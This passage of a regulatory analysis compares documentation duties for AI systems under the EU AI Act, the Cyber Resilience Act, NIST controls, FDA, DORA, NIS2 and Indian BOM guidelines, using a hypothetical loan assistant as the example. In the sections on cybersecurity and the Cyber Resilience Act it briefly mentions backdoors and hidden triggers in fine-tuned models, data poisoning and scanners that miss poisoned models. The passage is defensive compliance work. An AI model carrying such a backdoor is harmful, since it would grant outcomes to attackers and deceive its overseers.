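7. A list of the harmonised standards applied or, if there are none, a detailed description of how the provider met the requirements instead, with any other standards it used.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity, in which the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
9. A description of how the provider will evaluate the system's performance after sale, including a monitoring plan.

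Item 2 is the longest, with eight parts, and calls for most of the information about AI components. Part (a) covers the development steps, including any pre-trained models from other companies and how the provider used or modified them. The supplier would name its open-weight base model here and describe the fine-tuning. Part (b) covers design choices, such as what the system optimises for and what the designers assumed about the people it will assess. An asset register would not show whether the supplier trained its model to predict loan officers' decisions or borrowers' repayment.

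Part (c) covers the architecture and the computing resources used. Part (d) requires datasheets describing the training data's provenance and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. Part (e) requires an assessment of the human oversight the system needs. Part (g) covers testing, including metrics for potentially discriminatory effects, and requires test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. The supplier's retraining tickets would need only small changes to meet this last requirement. Part (h) consists only of the words "cybersecurity measures put in place".

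Part (f) covers changes the provider plans in advance, so it needs particular care when the supplier retrains a model every quarter. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the process of demonstrating that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The supplier can therefore describe its quarterly retraining in the file, with limits. If the plan allows a retraining to change up to 3% of recommendations on a fixed test set and one changes 9%, the supplier can no longer rely on the plan and has to consider whether it needs a new assessment.

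Annex IV of the AI Act does not require a hash of the model weights or a complete list of components. A supplier could name its base model without identifying the exact weights file and still provide some information under every heading. An authority might find such documentation inadequate, but it would have to base its argument on the documentation's general purpose.

### Logs

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its life. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists three purposes for which the logs must capture relevant events: identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitoring it after sale, and helping deployers monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end time of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems,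 so the loan-assistant supplier must decide which events are relevant.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) calls an ordinary log of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors insufficient for conformity with Article 12. It argues that many serious failures come from the way people and systems work together, such as confusion over who is responsible or a reviewer who does not properly check the outputs. If a bank employee approves 200 recommendations in ten minutes, the log could show 200 correct outputs and no errors. The paper's claim seems too strong as a general reading of the Act, which sets no minimum log contents for lending systems. But it would be hard to monitor the assistant's operation properly without knowing whether employees ever disagree with it, so the supplier would be wise to record each employee's decision and how long it took.

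The provider must keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Banks have a similar duty for the logs they control, as part of the records that financial services law already requires. Six months is short for lending, because the provider could lawfully have deleted the record of a recommendation by the time an applicant complains eight months later, even though it must keep the assistant's general documentation for years. The provider could justify keeping logs longer based on the time applicants have to bring a claim, subject to data protection law.

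### Cybersecurity and quality management

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use, so a bank will receive figures that no ISO certificate contains. The system must also resist outsiders' attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider needs measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list covers a backdoor in the base model.

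Providers of systems that continue to learn after sale must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The loan assistant has this risk because its recommendations influence the banks' decisions, which become training data for the next quarter.

The AI Act does not define how much security is "appropriate" under Article 15. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in this article and in the corresponding rule for general-purpose models. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* offers a yes-or-no checklist of evidence, such as whether the provider has documented error rates and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. The checklist is a reasonable way to find missing documents, but a supplier can answer yes to every question with a test report that shows poor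 results.

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system documented in written policies, procedures and instructions. The European Commission's *Article 17* lists thirteen aspects, from design control and data management to record-keeping, security of supply and staff responsibilities. An organisation with an AIMS will already have procedures for many of these. It probably will not have a procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities under Article 73, or the required strategy for regulatory compliance, which must cover conformity assessment and the management of modifications.

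The extent of the system must be proportionate to the company's size. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises may also comply with certain elements in a simplified way. The Commission must write guidelines for this. Before the 2026 amendment, only the smallest companies had this option.

### How long to keep the file and who can demand it

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18* gives a retention period of ten years after the provider puts the system on the market or into service. The provider must keep the technical documentation, the quality management documents, the declaration of conformity and any decisions by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses systems before sale. Article 18 does not explain how to count ten years for a system that changes every quarter, so counting from each new release is the safer choice. It also does not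 list weights or training data. The supplier can therefore keep a description of an old dataset for ten years while deleting the applications in it, which reduces the conflict with A.8.10 of ISO/IEC 27001.

Under Article 43, providers of most Annex III systems, including those for credit assessment, carry out the conformity assessment themselves, so the loan assistant does not need a notified body. The first bank may start using the assistant before anyone outside the company has read the technical documentation, which makes the authorities' power to demand it later more important.

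A national authority can make a reasoned request for all the information and documentation needed to demonstrate conformity, written in a language the authority can easily understand. It can also request the logs that the provider controls. Article 74 also gives authorities access to training, validation and test datasets and, under stricter conditions, to source code. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who must also supply the documents on request.

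Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that polices products already on sale. Since the 2026 amendment, they have had the right to receive it in accessible language and a machine-readable format. An equality body investigating loan refusals could obtain the supplier's discrimination tests this way.

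The bank has no right to see the technical file unless it becomes the provider. Under the AI Act it receives the instructions for use, so it should ask for access to the file in its contract. The bank must also write its own assessment of the assistant's effects on fundamental rights, which can refer to the bank's existing data protection assessment.

The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The loan-assistant supplier uses other companies' models, so a national authority supervises it. If the commercial model's provider sold its own loan assistant, the AI Office would supervise that provider and could enter its premises, copy its records and order it to retain documents. The Office could also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company complied.

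### Documentation of the models inside the system

The supplier cannot complete its file without information from the developers of its two models. Article 53 sets documentation requirements for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, providers must prepare technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request. They must also make information available to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems.

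The documentation for authorities follows Annex XI. DATUREX's *Annex XI* lists the opening items, which are the model's tasks, acceptable-use policies, release date, distribution methods, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. The full text in the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also lists the training process, the data and its provenance, the computing power used, and energy consumption. Providers of models with systemic risk, the most capable category, add details of their evaluations and adversarial tests.

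Companies that build on the model receive less information than authorities can obtain. ai-act-law.eu's *Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)* requires much the same general description, along with how the model interacts with outside hardware and software, technical requirements for integration, and some information about training data. It does not require evaluation results, so the commercial model's provider could comply fully without sharing the test results that the supplier wants for its own file. Article 53 requires providers to keep this information up to date but does not expressly require them to notify customers when they replace the weights.

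Article 25 may help more, because it requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model, tool or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty subject to fines. From December 2027, the system's provider will have a much stronger argument for obtaining test results and advance notice of changes than it has under the voluntary contract terms suggested in ISO/IEC 27002. A model supplier could still respond by prohibiting high-risk uses.

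Article 53 exempts the developer of an open-weight model from both sets of documentation if it publishes the weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk. A licence that restricts how people use the model may not qualify, so the supplier should read the base model's licence before assuming that the developer is exempt. Exempt developers must still publish a summary of the content they used for training, which gives the supplier some information to record about the data.

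Article 25 exempts those who publish tools and components under an open-source licence from the written agreement, but expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption. Read literally, it requires the developer of an open-source general-purpose model to have a written agreement with a supplier it may never have heard of. Standard terms published with the weights might be enough, but the Act does not specify whether they are.

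The supplier is unlikely to become the provider of a new general-purpose model through its own fine-tuning. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies modifying a model take on a provider's duties only in exceptional cases.

### The Cyber Resilience Act file

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including software that customers install. If the supplier gives banks a version of the loan assistant to run on their own servers, the supplier is a manufacturer under the Act. If banks only use the assistant through a browser, it is probably outside the Act, although other rules such as NIS2 may apply. The Act also covers remote processing that a product needs, but only where the manufacturer designed the software or is responsible for its design. The commercial model probably does not meet this condition, even though the assistant needs it to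 write letters.

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to identify and document the vulnerabilities and components in their products, including by drawing up a software bill of materials (SBOM) in a commonly used, machine-readable format. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the libraries that the developers included directly. Many companies could have met this low minimum without listing Log4j, the library behind the Log4Shell vulnerability, because it was often a dependency of another dependency.

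It is also doubtful whether this Act requires an SBOM to include models. The Act defines a component as software or hardware, and software as computer code, which arguably excludes weights and datasets, much as the CISA guidance does. A supplier that listed only the assistant's libraries could reasonably argue that its SBOM was complete.

Annex VII lists what the technical file must contain:

- a general description of the product, including its purpose, the software versions relevant to compliance and the user instructions;
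- its design, development and production, with the system architecture;
- the process for handling vulnerabilities, including the SBOM, the disclosure policy, a contact address for reports and the means of distributing updates securely;
- the cybersecurity risk assessment;
- the reasons for the chosen support period, during which the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities;
- the standards applied, or the alternative solutions used;
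- test reports;
- the EU declaration of conformity.

A market surveillance authority can also request the SBOM if it needs to check compliance. The manufacturer does not have to publish the SBOM or give it to customers. It must keep the technical documentation for at least ten years after putting the product on the market, or for the support period if that is longer.

The reporting duty already applies. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident affecting the product's security, must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. If an attacker used a hidden trigger in the fine-tuned model to obtain a loan, this could well count as exploiting a vulnerability. The supplier would then have 24 hours to identify the affected product and, where possible, the countries where it was sold, which would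 be difficult if the supplier had not recorded which weights each release contained.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both that act and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's vulnerability handling meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The 2026 amendment repeated this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act to make it easier to find.

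This rule saves the supplier from proving the same security measures twice, but the supplier must still consider attacks on the model. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for such a system should cover data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so the AI Act alone still governs accuracy, robustness, data quality and human oversight.

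### Why an ISO certificate gives no presumption of conformity

If a provider follows a harmonised standard, the authority inspecting its system presumes that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This presumption of conformity means that the provider does not have to justify each technical choice from the beginning, but the authority can still show that the system does not meet the requirements.

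Article 40 of the AI Act grants the presumption of conformity only for standards whose references the Commission has published in the Official Journal of the EU. Articles 41 and 42 add other routes. Providers can follow common specifications, which the Commission can adopt if suitable standards are missing, comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, or hold a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme listed in the Official Journal. For one data requirement, they can train and test the system on data that reflects the setting where people will use it. A certificate under ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 does not give the presumption, and the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 in 2026 did not change this.

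The presumption of conformity applies to an AI system, which must itself reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security, whereas both ISO certificates cover a management system, in which the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

A certificate is still worth including in the technical documentation. Under item 7 of Annex IV, a provider that has not applied harmonised standards must list the other standards it used and describe its solutions. The supplier can cite ISO/IEC 27001 there and use its records to show how it restricts access to the weights. It would then have to explain what else it did to meet each requirement.

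European standards bodies are writing standards specifically for the AI Act. The most relevant to Article 17 is prEN 18286, a draft standard on quality management. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes it as turning the article into controls that organisations can implement and audit. According to VDE, the German electrical engineering association, an organisation starts with a quality policy and a compliance strategy and then assigns responsibilities. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, numbers the same standard prEN 18228, so it is safer to search for its title, *Quality Management System for EU AI Act Regulatory Purposes*.

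CMS explains that the standard will give a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers once it is adopted and cited in the Official Journal. The draft gives no such presumption. Even after citation, the scope of the presumption is somewhat unclear. For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants it only for Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the quality management duty is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment to Article 40(2) refers to a presumption for both sections but did not change Article 40(1).

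The draft standard on AI cybersecurity, prEN 18282, is meant to support Article 15 of the AI Act. It would also need to be adopted and cited in the Official Journal before it could give a presumption of conformity. When Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, they still described standards as delayed. The supplier can use the drafts to organise its work, but should check the Official Journal before claiming a presumption of conformity from either draft. It should do the same for ETSI EN 304 223, because a standard published by ETSI has not necessarily been cited there.

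### The loan assistant's file

If the supplier has both management systems and has included the loan assistant in their scopes, it already has much of the material. The table shows what it could reuse.

| Part of the file | What existing ISO records supply | What the supplier must write anew |
|---|---|---|
| General description (AI Act, item 1) | Purpose, owner and versions from the asset register; user documentation under A.6.2.7 of ISO/IEC 42001 | How each version relates to earlier ones; instructions with declared accuracy |
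| Base model and development steps (2a) | Source, hash and licence under A.5.21 and A.5.32 | How fine-tuning changed the model |
| Design and architecture (2b, 2c) | Tools and computing resources under A.4.4 and A.4.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 | What the model optimises for; assumptions about applicants; trade-offs |
| Training data (2d) | Provenance, labelling and known biases under A.4.3 and A.7.5 of ISO/IEC 42001 | Little for the loan applications; whatever the developer discloses for the base model |
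| Human oversight (2e) | Parts of the impact assessment | An assessment of the oversight measures that Article 14 requires |
| Planned changes and change history (2f, 6) | Retraining tickets under A.8.32 | Limits for future retraining; a summary across releases |
| Tests and metrics (2g, 3, 4) | Release tests under A.6.2.4 of ISO/IEC 42001 | Signed reports; accuracy by group; reasons for choosing the metrics |
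| Cybersecurity (2h) | Statement of Applicability, access reviews, penetration tests | Measures against each relevant attack in Article 15 |
| Risk management (5) | Both risk registers | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, treated as Article 9 requires |
| Standards applied (7) | Certificates and their scopes | How the system meets each legal requirement |
| Declaration of conformity (8) | Nothing | The whole document |
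| Monitoring after sale (9) | Monitoring records under A.8.16 | A plan for this system |
| SBOM and vulnerability handling (Cyber Resilience Act) | Library scans and patch records under A.8.8 | A machine-readable SBOM; a disclosure policy if none exists |
| Product risk assessment and support period (Cyber Resilience Act) | Relevant entries in the ISMS risk register | An assessment of the product in customers' hands; reasons for the support period |

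Most of the new work is explanation and judgement. An engineer can export the list of software versions in minutes, but somebody has to explain why 92% accuracy is acceptable for a lending model and decide what to do if accuracy is only 84% for applicants under 25. The supplier may want to wait for the Commission's template before writing the monitoring plan, but the template is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

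### Would an AI bill of materials help?

Neither Act requires an AIBOM by name. Morgan Lewis suggests that following the G7 guidance could help with at least some AI Act duties, which can be checked against Annex IV. The annex has 23 entries if the lettered parts of items 1 and 2 are counted separately. An inventory of models, datasets, services and libraries would contribute to about seven of them: the system's version, the outside systems it interacts with, software versions, pre-trained components, architecture, data provenance and changes over time. It would not complete any of these entries alone. The entry on pre-trained components, for example, also requires the supplier to explain how it modified the base model.

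An AIBOM would contribute almost nothing to the entries on human oversight, suitable metrics or risk management. A vendor that promises AI Act compliance from an inventory tool is therefore exaggerating considerably. The case for an AIBOM is stronger under the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires an SBOM that the supplier could extend to its models at modest extra cost.

The inventory would be most useful after the first version of the file is finished. Over ten years of quarterly retraining, the supplier will produce about 40 models. If researchers then report that somebody tampered with the base model, an authority may ask which releases contained it. A script could find them in seconds from 40 linked inventories, while an employee reading 40 descriptions might need days, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires an early warning within 24 hours. The supplier could also find them with a well-kept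 asset register that includes hashes and version links, so the advantage comes from keeping accurate records for every release, in any format.

An inaccurate AIBOM could make the supplier's position worse, because the AI Act allows fines for giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. If a tool-generated inventory omits the commercial model and the supplier sends it to a regulator without checking it, the supplier is responsible for the omission.

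## Evidence required by United States rules and by sector regulators

The United States has no general federal law that, like the EU's AI Act, requires a technical file for high-risk AI systems. Federal requirements for evidence come mainly from the security controls agencies apply to their own systems, from purchasing contracts and from industry regulators.

Suppose a US agency that guarantees small-business loans buys the loan assistant and runs it on government servers. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires the agency to protect the assistant with controls from Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalogue from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The same requirement applies to contractors that run systems for an agency. For a private bank, the catalogue is only guidance unless a contract requires it.

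### Inventory, scanning and provenance in SP 800-53

The agency first rates the harm that a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would cause as low, moderate or high. Each rating has a baseline, a preselected set of controls that the agency may adjust if it documents its reasons. A senior official then reviews the evidence and decides whether the system may operate. The decision covers one named system, whereas an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system whose controls the organisation chose on the basis of its own risk assessment.

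The federal controls are also more detailed. A.5.9 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires an inventory with owners and leaves the rest to guidance. Its federal counterpart, CM-8, requires an inventory that accurately reflects the system, includes all its components and counts none twice. The agency must decide what to record about each component and how often to review the inventory. At the moderate level, it must also have an automated way to detect unauthorised hardware, software and firmware. This could find an unregistered model, which an auditor sampling from the register would miss.

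CM-8 does not mention models or datasets. NIST describes components as information technology assets that include hardware, software and firmware, and lets the agency decide how finely to divide them. A single inventory entry for the whole loan assistant would be harder to defend under CM-8 than under A.5.9, because CM-8 covers all components. But the agency could argue that the model's weights belong to a software package it has already listed.

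RA-5 covers vulnerability monitoring and scanning. The agency must scan at a frequency it sets, and again when somebody reports a new vulnerability that could affect the system. It must analyse the results and fix genuine vulnerabilities within response times it also sets. An assessor can therefore compare the dates of the scan report and the repair with each other and with the agency's deadline, whereas A.8.8 of ISO/IEC 27001 requires only "appropriate measures". However, as with A.8.8, a scanner can meet RA-5 in full and still miss a poisoned model, because RA-5 calls for tools that use common standards for listing flaws and measuring their impact.

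SR-4 requires an agency to document, monitor and maintain valid provenance for the systems, components and associated data that the agency specifies. ISO/IEC 27002 only recommends tracing critical components to their origin. Because SR-4 covers data, an agency could apply it as written to the past loan applications and the base model. But none of the three baselines includes SR-4, so it applies only if an agency adds it, and many assessors will never have a reason to ask about it.

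NIST's assessment manual, SP 800-53A, breaks each control into separate findings and lists the records to examine, the people to interview and the mechanisms to test. For CM-8, an assessor must make separate findings on whether the register is accurate and whether it is complete. This leaves less to dispute about whether the register is detailed enough, although the agency still sets the level of detail.

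### Secure development practices

SP 800-218, the Secure Software Development Framework, describes how to build software rather than how to run it. It recommends that producers let customers verify the integrity of each release and keep provenance data for its components, for example in an SBOM. The framework is guidance, and a software company has to follow it only if a customer writes it into a contract.

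NIST added SP 800-218A, a profile for generative AI and large general-purpose models, in July 2024. It treats model weights and training data as assets that themselves need protection. It recommends that developers check data for poisoning and tampering before training, track its provenance when known, and state which data has no known provenance. The last recommendation suits the open-weight base model, whose training data the supplier cannot trace, because recording the gap shows that the supplier did not overlook the question.

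The profile has no legal force of its own, and connecting it to the binding controls takes work. NIST (2025) describes a mapping between SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A as useful but dependent on resources. Until that mapping exists, the supplier cannot look up which of its development records would satisfy SR-4.

### NIST's unfinished guidance for AI

NIST is trying to fill these gaps with control overlays, which adapt a set of existing controls to a particular kind of system. These overlays explain what each control means for models, training data and agents. NIST does not require anyone to use them.

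Federal agencies now write "super intelligence" (SI) where they used to write "artificial intelligence", following a White House executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, records the change of name on 20 October 2026, so anyone searching for the overlays now needs the new term. NIST left its older documents unchanged, and both terms are still used for the same work.

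The project covers five uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI development. The loan assistant would need more than one overlay, because its fine-tuned model makes predictions and its commercial model writes letters. NIST intends organisations to combine overlays.

The most detailed text so far is an outline of the predictive-AI overlay, which NIST (2026) issued for a workshop in January. It assumes that the organisation already applies the moderate baseline and works through two scenarios. In one, a model screens job applicants, and the organisation updates it after successful and unsuccessful hires. This model is similar to the loan assistant, which learns from past lending decisions.

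Some of the proposed explanations would help an assessor directly:

- For CM-2, on baseline configurations, organisations consider models, data settings and training pipelines as part of the configuration they record.
- For CM-4, on analysing the impact of changes, they consider that a minor change of settings could significantly alter a model's behaviour or introduce bias.
- For AC-6, on least privilege, they consider giving each training pipeline its own identity, with access only to specific datasets and models.
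- For RA-5, they scan at deployment, after significant changes to a model or pipeline, and at intervals based on risk.

The supplier's quarterly retraining would probably trigger a scan under the RA-5 proposal. The outline tells organisations to adapt their tools to AI libraries and model files but does not explain how a tool could find a weakness in a model's weights.

The outline covers eleven controls and enhancements without modifying any of their requirements. It recommends a scanning schedule for RA-5 and adds only explanation to the other ten. Agencies can keep their existing controls, which makes the overlay easier to adopt, but an assessor who wants a hash for every weights file would still have to argue from the explanation rather than from a requirement. SR-4 is on a list of further controls proposed for inclusion but has no text yet. CM-8, the inventory control, is on neither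 list, although CM-2, which is also in the baseline, received an AI explanation. NIST describes the selection as incomplete, so a later draft could add CM-8.

NIST planned to publish drafts of the overview and the predictive-AI overlay by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June), and to finish all the volumes in 2027 if resources allowed. In late October its project page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. The overlays are based on NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which is also changing. In November NIST (2026) released a new draft of the taxonomy that now concentrates on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

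A separate project applies NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists 106 security outcomes, such as "inventories of software are maintained". NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, gives each outcome a priority from 1 to 3 in each of three areas: securing AI systems, using AI in cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

Where an organisation uses AI for cyber defence, the draft recommends an inventory of models, APIs, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. For securing AI systems themselves, which is what the loan assistant needs, the same row states that standard practices apply and that embedded AI can be hard to identify. The longer list would be sensible for both purposes. The draft gives data inventories the highest priority. It also recommends tracking the provenance of datasets and suggests recording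 changes that a program makes to data in memory during training, which a file listing would not show.

The draft also recommends requiring vendors to disclose the scope of their models and data. Because the draft is only guidance, it gives a small customer no more power to obtain that information than ISO/IEC 27002 does. NIST's current project page, *Cyber AI Profile*, lists the project's status as reviewing comments. NIST had planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

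### What federal buyers can demand

A 2022 policy required agencies to obtain statements from producers of certain software that they followed secure development practices based on SP 800-218. Agencies began collecting these statements on a standard form in 2024. The White House Office of Management and Budget ended the requirement in January 2026 with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which rescinded two earlier policies. Vought described their procedures as unproven and burdensome and objected that they neglected insecure hardware.

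Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop assurance policies that match their risks. They may keep using the old form. They may also use contracts to require producers to supply a current SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, that SBOM should describe the production environment. The memorandum does not mention models or datasets.

The loan-assistant supplier could now sell to one agency that wants the form, another that wants an SBOM and a third that wants neither. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move from uniform requirements to ones that each agency tailors. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) recounts that the administration had earlier withdrawn a plan to write the form into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main body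 of federal purchasing rules. That withdrawal had already made a government-wide rule less likely.

The change has some merit. A producer's signed statement about its own practices is weak evidence, and an agency that understands its risks can ask better questions than those on a form. But an agency without that expertise may ask nothing, and a supplier with ten federal customers may have to answer ten different questionnaires.

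The Pentagon has gone further for Golden Dome, the planned US missile-defence system. In July 2025 its acting chief information officer set 18 cybersecurity requirements for the programme. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors*, vendors must provide a complete bill of materials covering hardware, software, firmware, microelectronics, chemicals and raw materials. These categories do not include AI models or training data. The law firm added that few federal solicitations contained SBOM requirements in autumn 2025.

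Congress later addressed AI more directly in the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which directed the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and include it in its purchasing rules. The act instructs the Pentagon, so the requirements bind a contractor only once they are in its contract.

An executive order of July 2025 set principles on truthfulness and political neutrality for large language models bought under federal contracts. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders to Boost Industry* reported that these contracts must include clauses that could make vendors pay for violations. In December 2025 the budget office instructed agencies to obtain an acceptable-use policy, user guidance, a way for users to report problems, and model, system or data cards. These instructions are unusual among the federal rules because they both bind agencies and name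 AI documentation. However, they are meant to check a model's answers, and a vendor could supply every document without identifying the exact weights it runs.

An agency that wants better evidence about components could follow the proposal in *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). Friedman led much of the US government's earlier work on SBOMs. The proposal would require a vendor to know what its product contains, but would not yet prescribe a format for listing the contents. The vendor would also have to respond to new information about risks, answer questions about particular components, and record what it does not know, such as the origin of a dataset.

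One precedent is PCI DSS 4.0, the card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and the third-party components in it but prescribes few details. Card companies enforce this private standard through contracts. The other precedent is a provision of the 2023 defence authorisation act, which requires government contractors to certify that they do not use semiconductor products from three named Chinese companies. A contractor needs good records of its parts to certify this honestly, even though the government does not ask for the full list.

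Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge a weakness in the proposal, which is that the customer never sees the data and must trust the vendor that it exists. They point to contract law and the penalties for false claims against the government as a partial remedy. They still prefer the proposal to an immediate demand for AIBOMs, because nobody has agreed on the minimum contents and vendors would have to prepare similar data in a different form for each customer. This seems right for the lending agency, which could require the supplier by contract to state within two days whether the assistant contains a particular base model, and then test that promise once a year with a real question. A supplier with no inventory would struggle to answer in time.

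### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has stronger powers over components, because it can keep a product off the market. For example, software that flags possible strokes on brain scans is likely to be a "cyber device" under section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act if it can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An application to sell such a device must include an SBOM listing commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software components, and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale.

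These duties are binding and have applied to new applications since March 2023. For the SBOM's format, FDA guidance recommends a machine-readable file, along with each component's level of support, its end-of-support date and an assessment of its known vulnerabilities. A manufacturer may take another approach if it satisfies the law, but the reviewer will probably question a scanned list of libraries.

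Section 524B does not name models or datasets, so the stroke software's SBOM could be complete without listing the model, its most important component. The FDA covers the model in other parts of the application. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended describing the model, how it was trained, and the data used to train and test it. A manufacturer can also seek approval for a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the model, how the manufacturer will test them, and their possible effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan resembles the account of planned changes in the AI Act's technical documentation, but the FDA reads the plan before anyone uses the product.

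### Financial firms and essential services in the EU

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for information and communication technology services. The firm must show which contracts support critical or important functions and give the register to its supervisor on request. Supervisors also collect the registers every year.

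Another regulation prescribes the register's templates, with codes for types of service and standard identifiers for companies. Firms submit the data in a structured format that a computer can check, so a supervisor can search thousands of registers to see how many banks depend on the same provider. An SBOM similarly helps find a shared library, but the DORA register lists companies and contracts rather than components.

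A bank would record its contract with the loan assistant's supplier. If the assistant supports a critical or important function, the bank would also record the subcontractors that effectively underpin the service, which could include the commercial model's provider. The open-weight model would probably not appear, because its developer has no service contract with anyone in the chain. The list of service types also has no category for AI. A supervisor could therefore see that 300 banks buy software from one supplier without learning that all 300 rely on the same base model.

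Other parts of DORA apply more directly to components. Firms must identify and document their information and technology assets, and the detailed rules on vulnerability management require them to track third-party libraries, including open-source ones, in services that support critical or important functions. A bank needs its supplier's help to do this for software it did not write. An SBOM would list the libraries, but a bank that wants the same information about models has to ask for it separately.

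The NIS2 Directive (EU) 2022/2555 sets cybersecurity duties for essential and important services such as energy, transport, healthcare and digital infrastructure. It takes effect through national laws, so the details differ between countries. Article 21 lists the subjects that an organisation's security measures must cover, including asset management, supply-chain security and vulnerability handling. For banks, DORA takes precedence on these matters.

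The supplier itself may come under NIS2 if it offers the assistant over the internet, because a hosted application can count as a cloud computing service. In that case Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690 applies directly and is more specific than the directive. The supplier must keep a complete, accurate, up-to-date and consistent inventory of its assets, with a traceable record of changes. It must also keep a register of its direct suppliers and what they provide. The regulation is binding, but it has the same problem as A.5.9, since it lets the company choose an appropriate level of detail and doesn't mention models or datasets.

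Under NIS2, national authorities can inspect organisations, request documents and order security audits. They can supervise essential entities at any time, but they act against important entities mainly when they have evidence of a breach. After an incident, authorities could therefore examine an inventory much more closely than the certification auditor who accepted it did.

### India's guidelines name the AIBOM

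India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has gone further in naming AI components. Version 2.0 of its *Technical Guidelines on SBOM, QBOM & CBOM, AIBOM, HBOM* (2025), dated 9 July 2025, extends earlier guidance on SBOMs to bills of materials for AI, hardware, cryptography and quantum technology, according to Khaitan & Co's *CERT-In's Expanded BOM Guidelines* (2025).

AZB & Partners' *CERT-In's New BOM Guidelines* (2025) describes the framework as voluntary and not legally binding. An Indian company that builds a loan assistant without an AIBOM therefore commits no offence. But a public body could copy the guidelines into a tender, which would make them binding on the winning bidder.

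Financial regulators in India have already given the ordinary SBOM more weight. KPMG's *SBOM in India's regulatory landscape* (2025) cites a cybersecurity framework that the Securities and Exchange Board of India issued in August 2024 and a Reserve Bank of India advisory from that November on CERT-In's SBOM guidelines. The framework requires firms supervised by the securities regulator to obtain SBOMs for critical software. Both documents came out before CERT-In added AI to its guidelines, so neither made AIBOMs mandatory. They do show how an AIBOM requirement could arise, since a sector regulator can make a voluntary technical document compulsory for the firms it supervises with a single circular.

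### The rules compared

| Rule | Force | Who must comply | Document | Machine-readable? | Names AI components? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53: CM-8 and RA-5 | Binding through federal law | US agencies and contractors running their systems | Component inventory; scan and repair records | Not required for the inventory; RA-5 requires interoperable tools | No |
| SP 800-53: SR-4 | Binding only if the agency selects it | The same | Provenance records | No | No, but it covers associated data |
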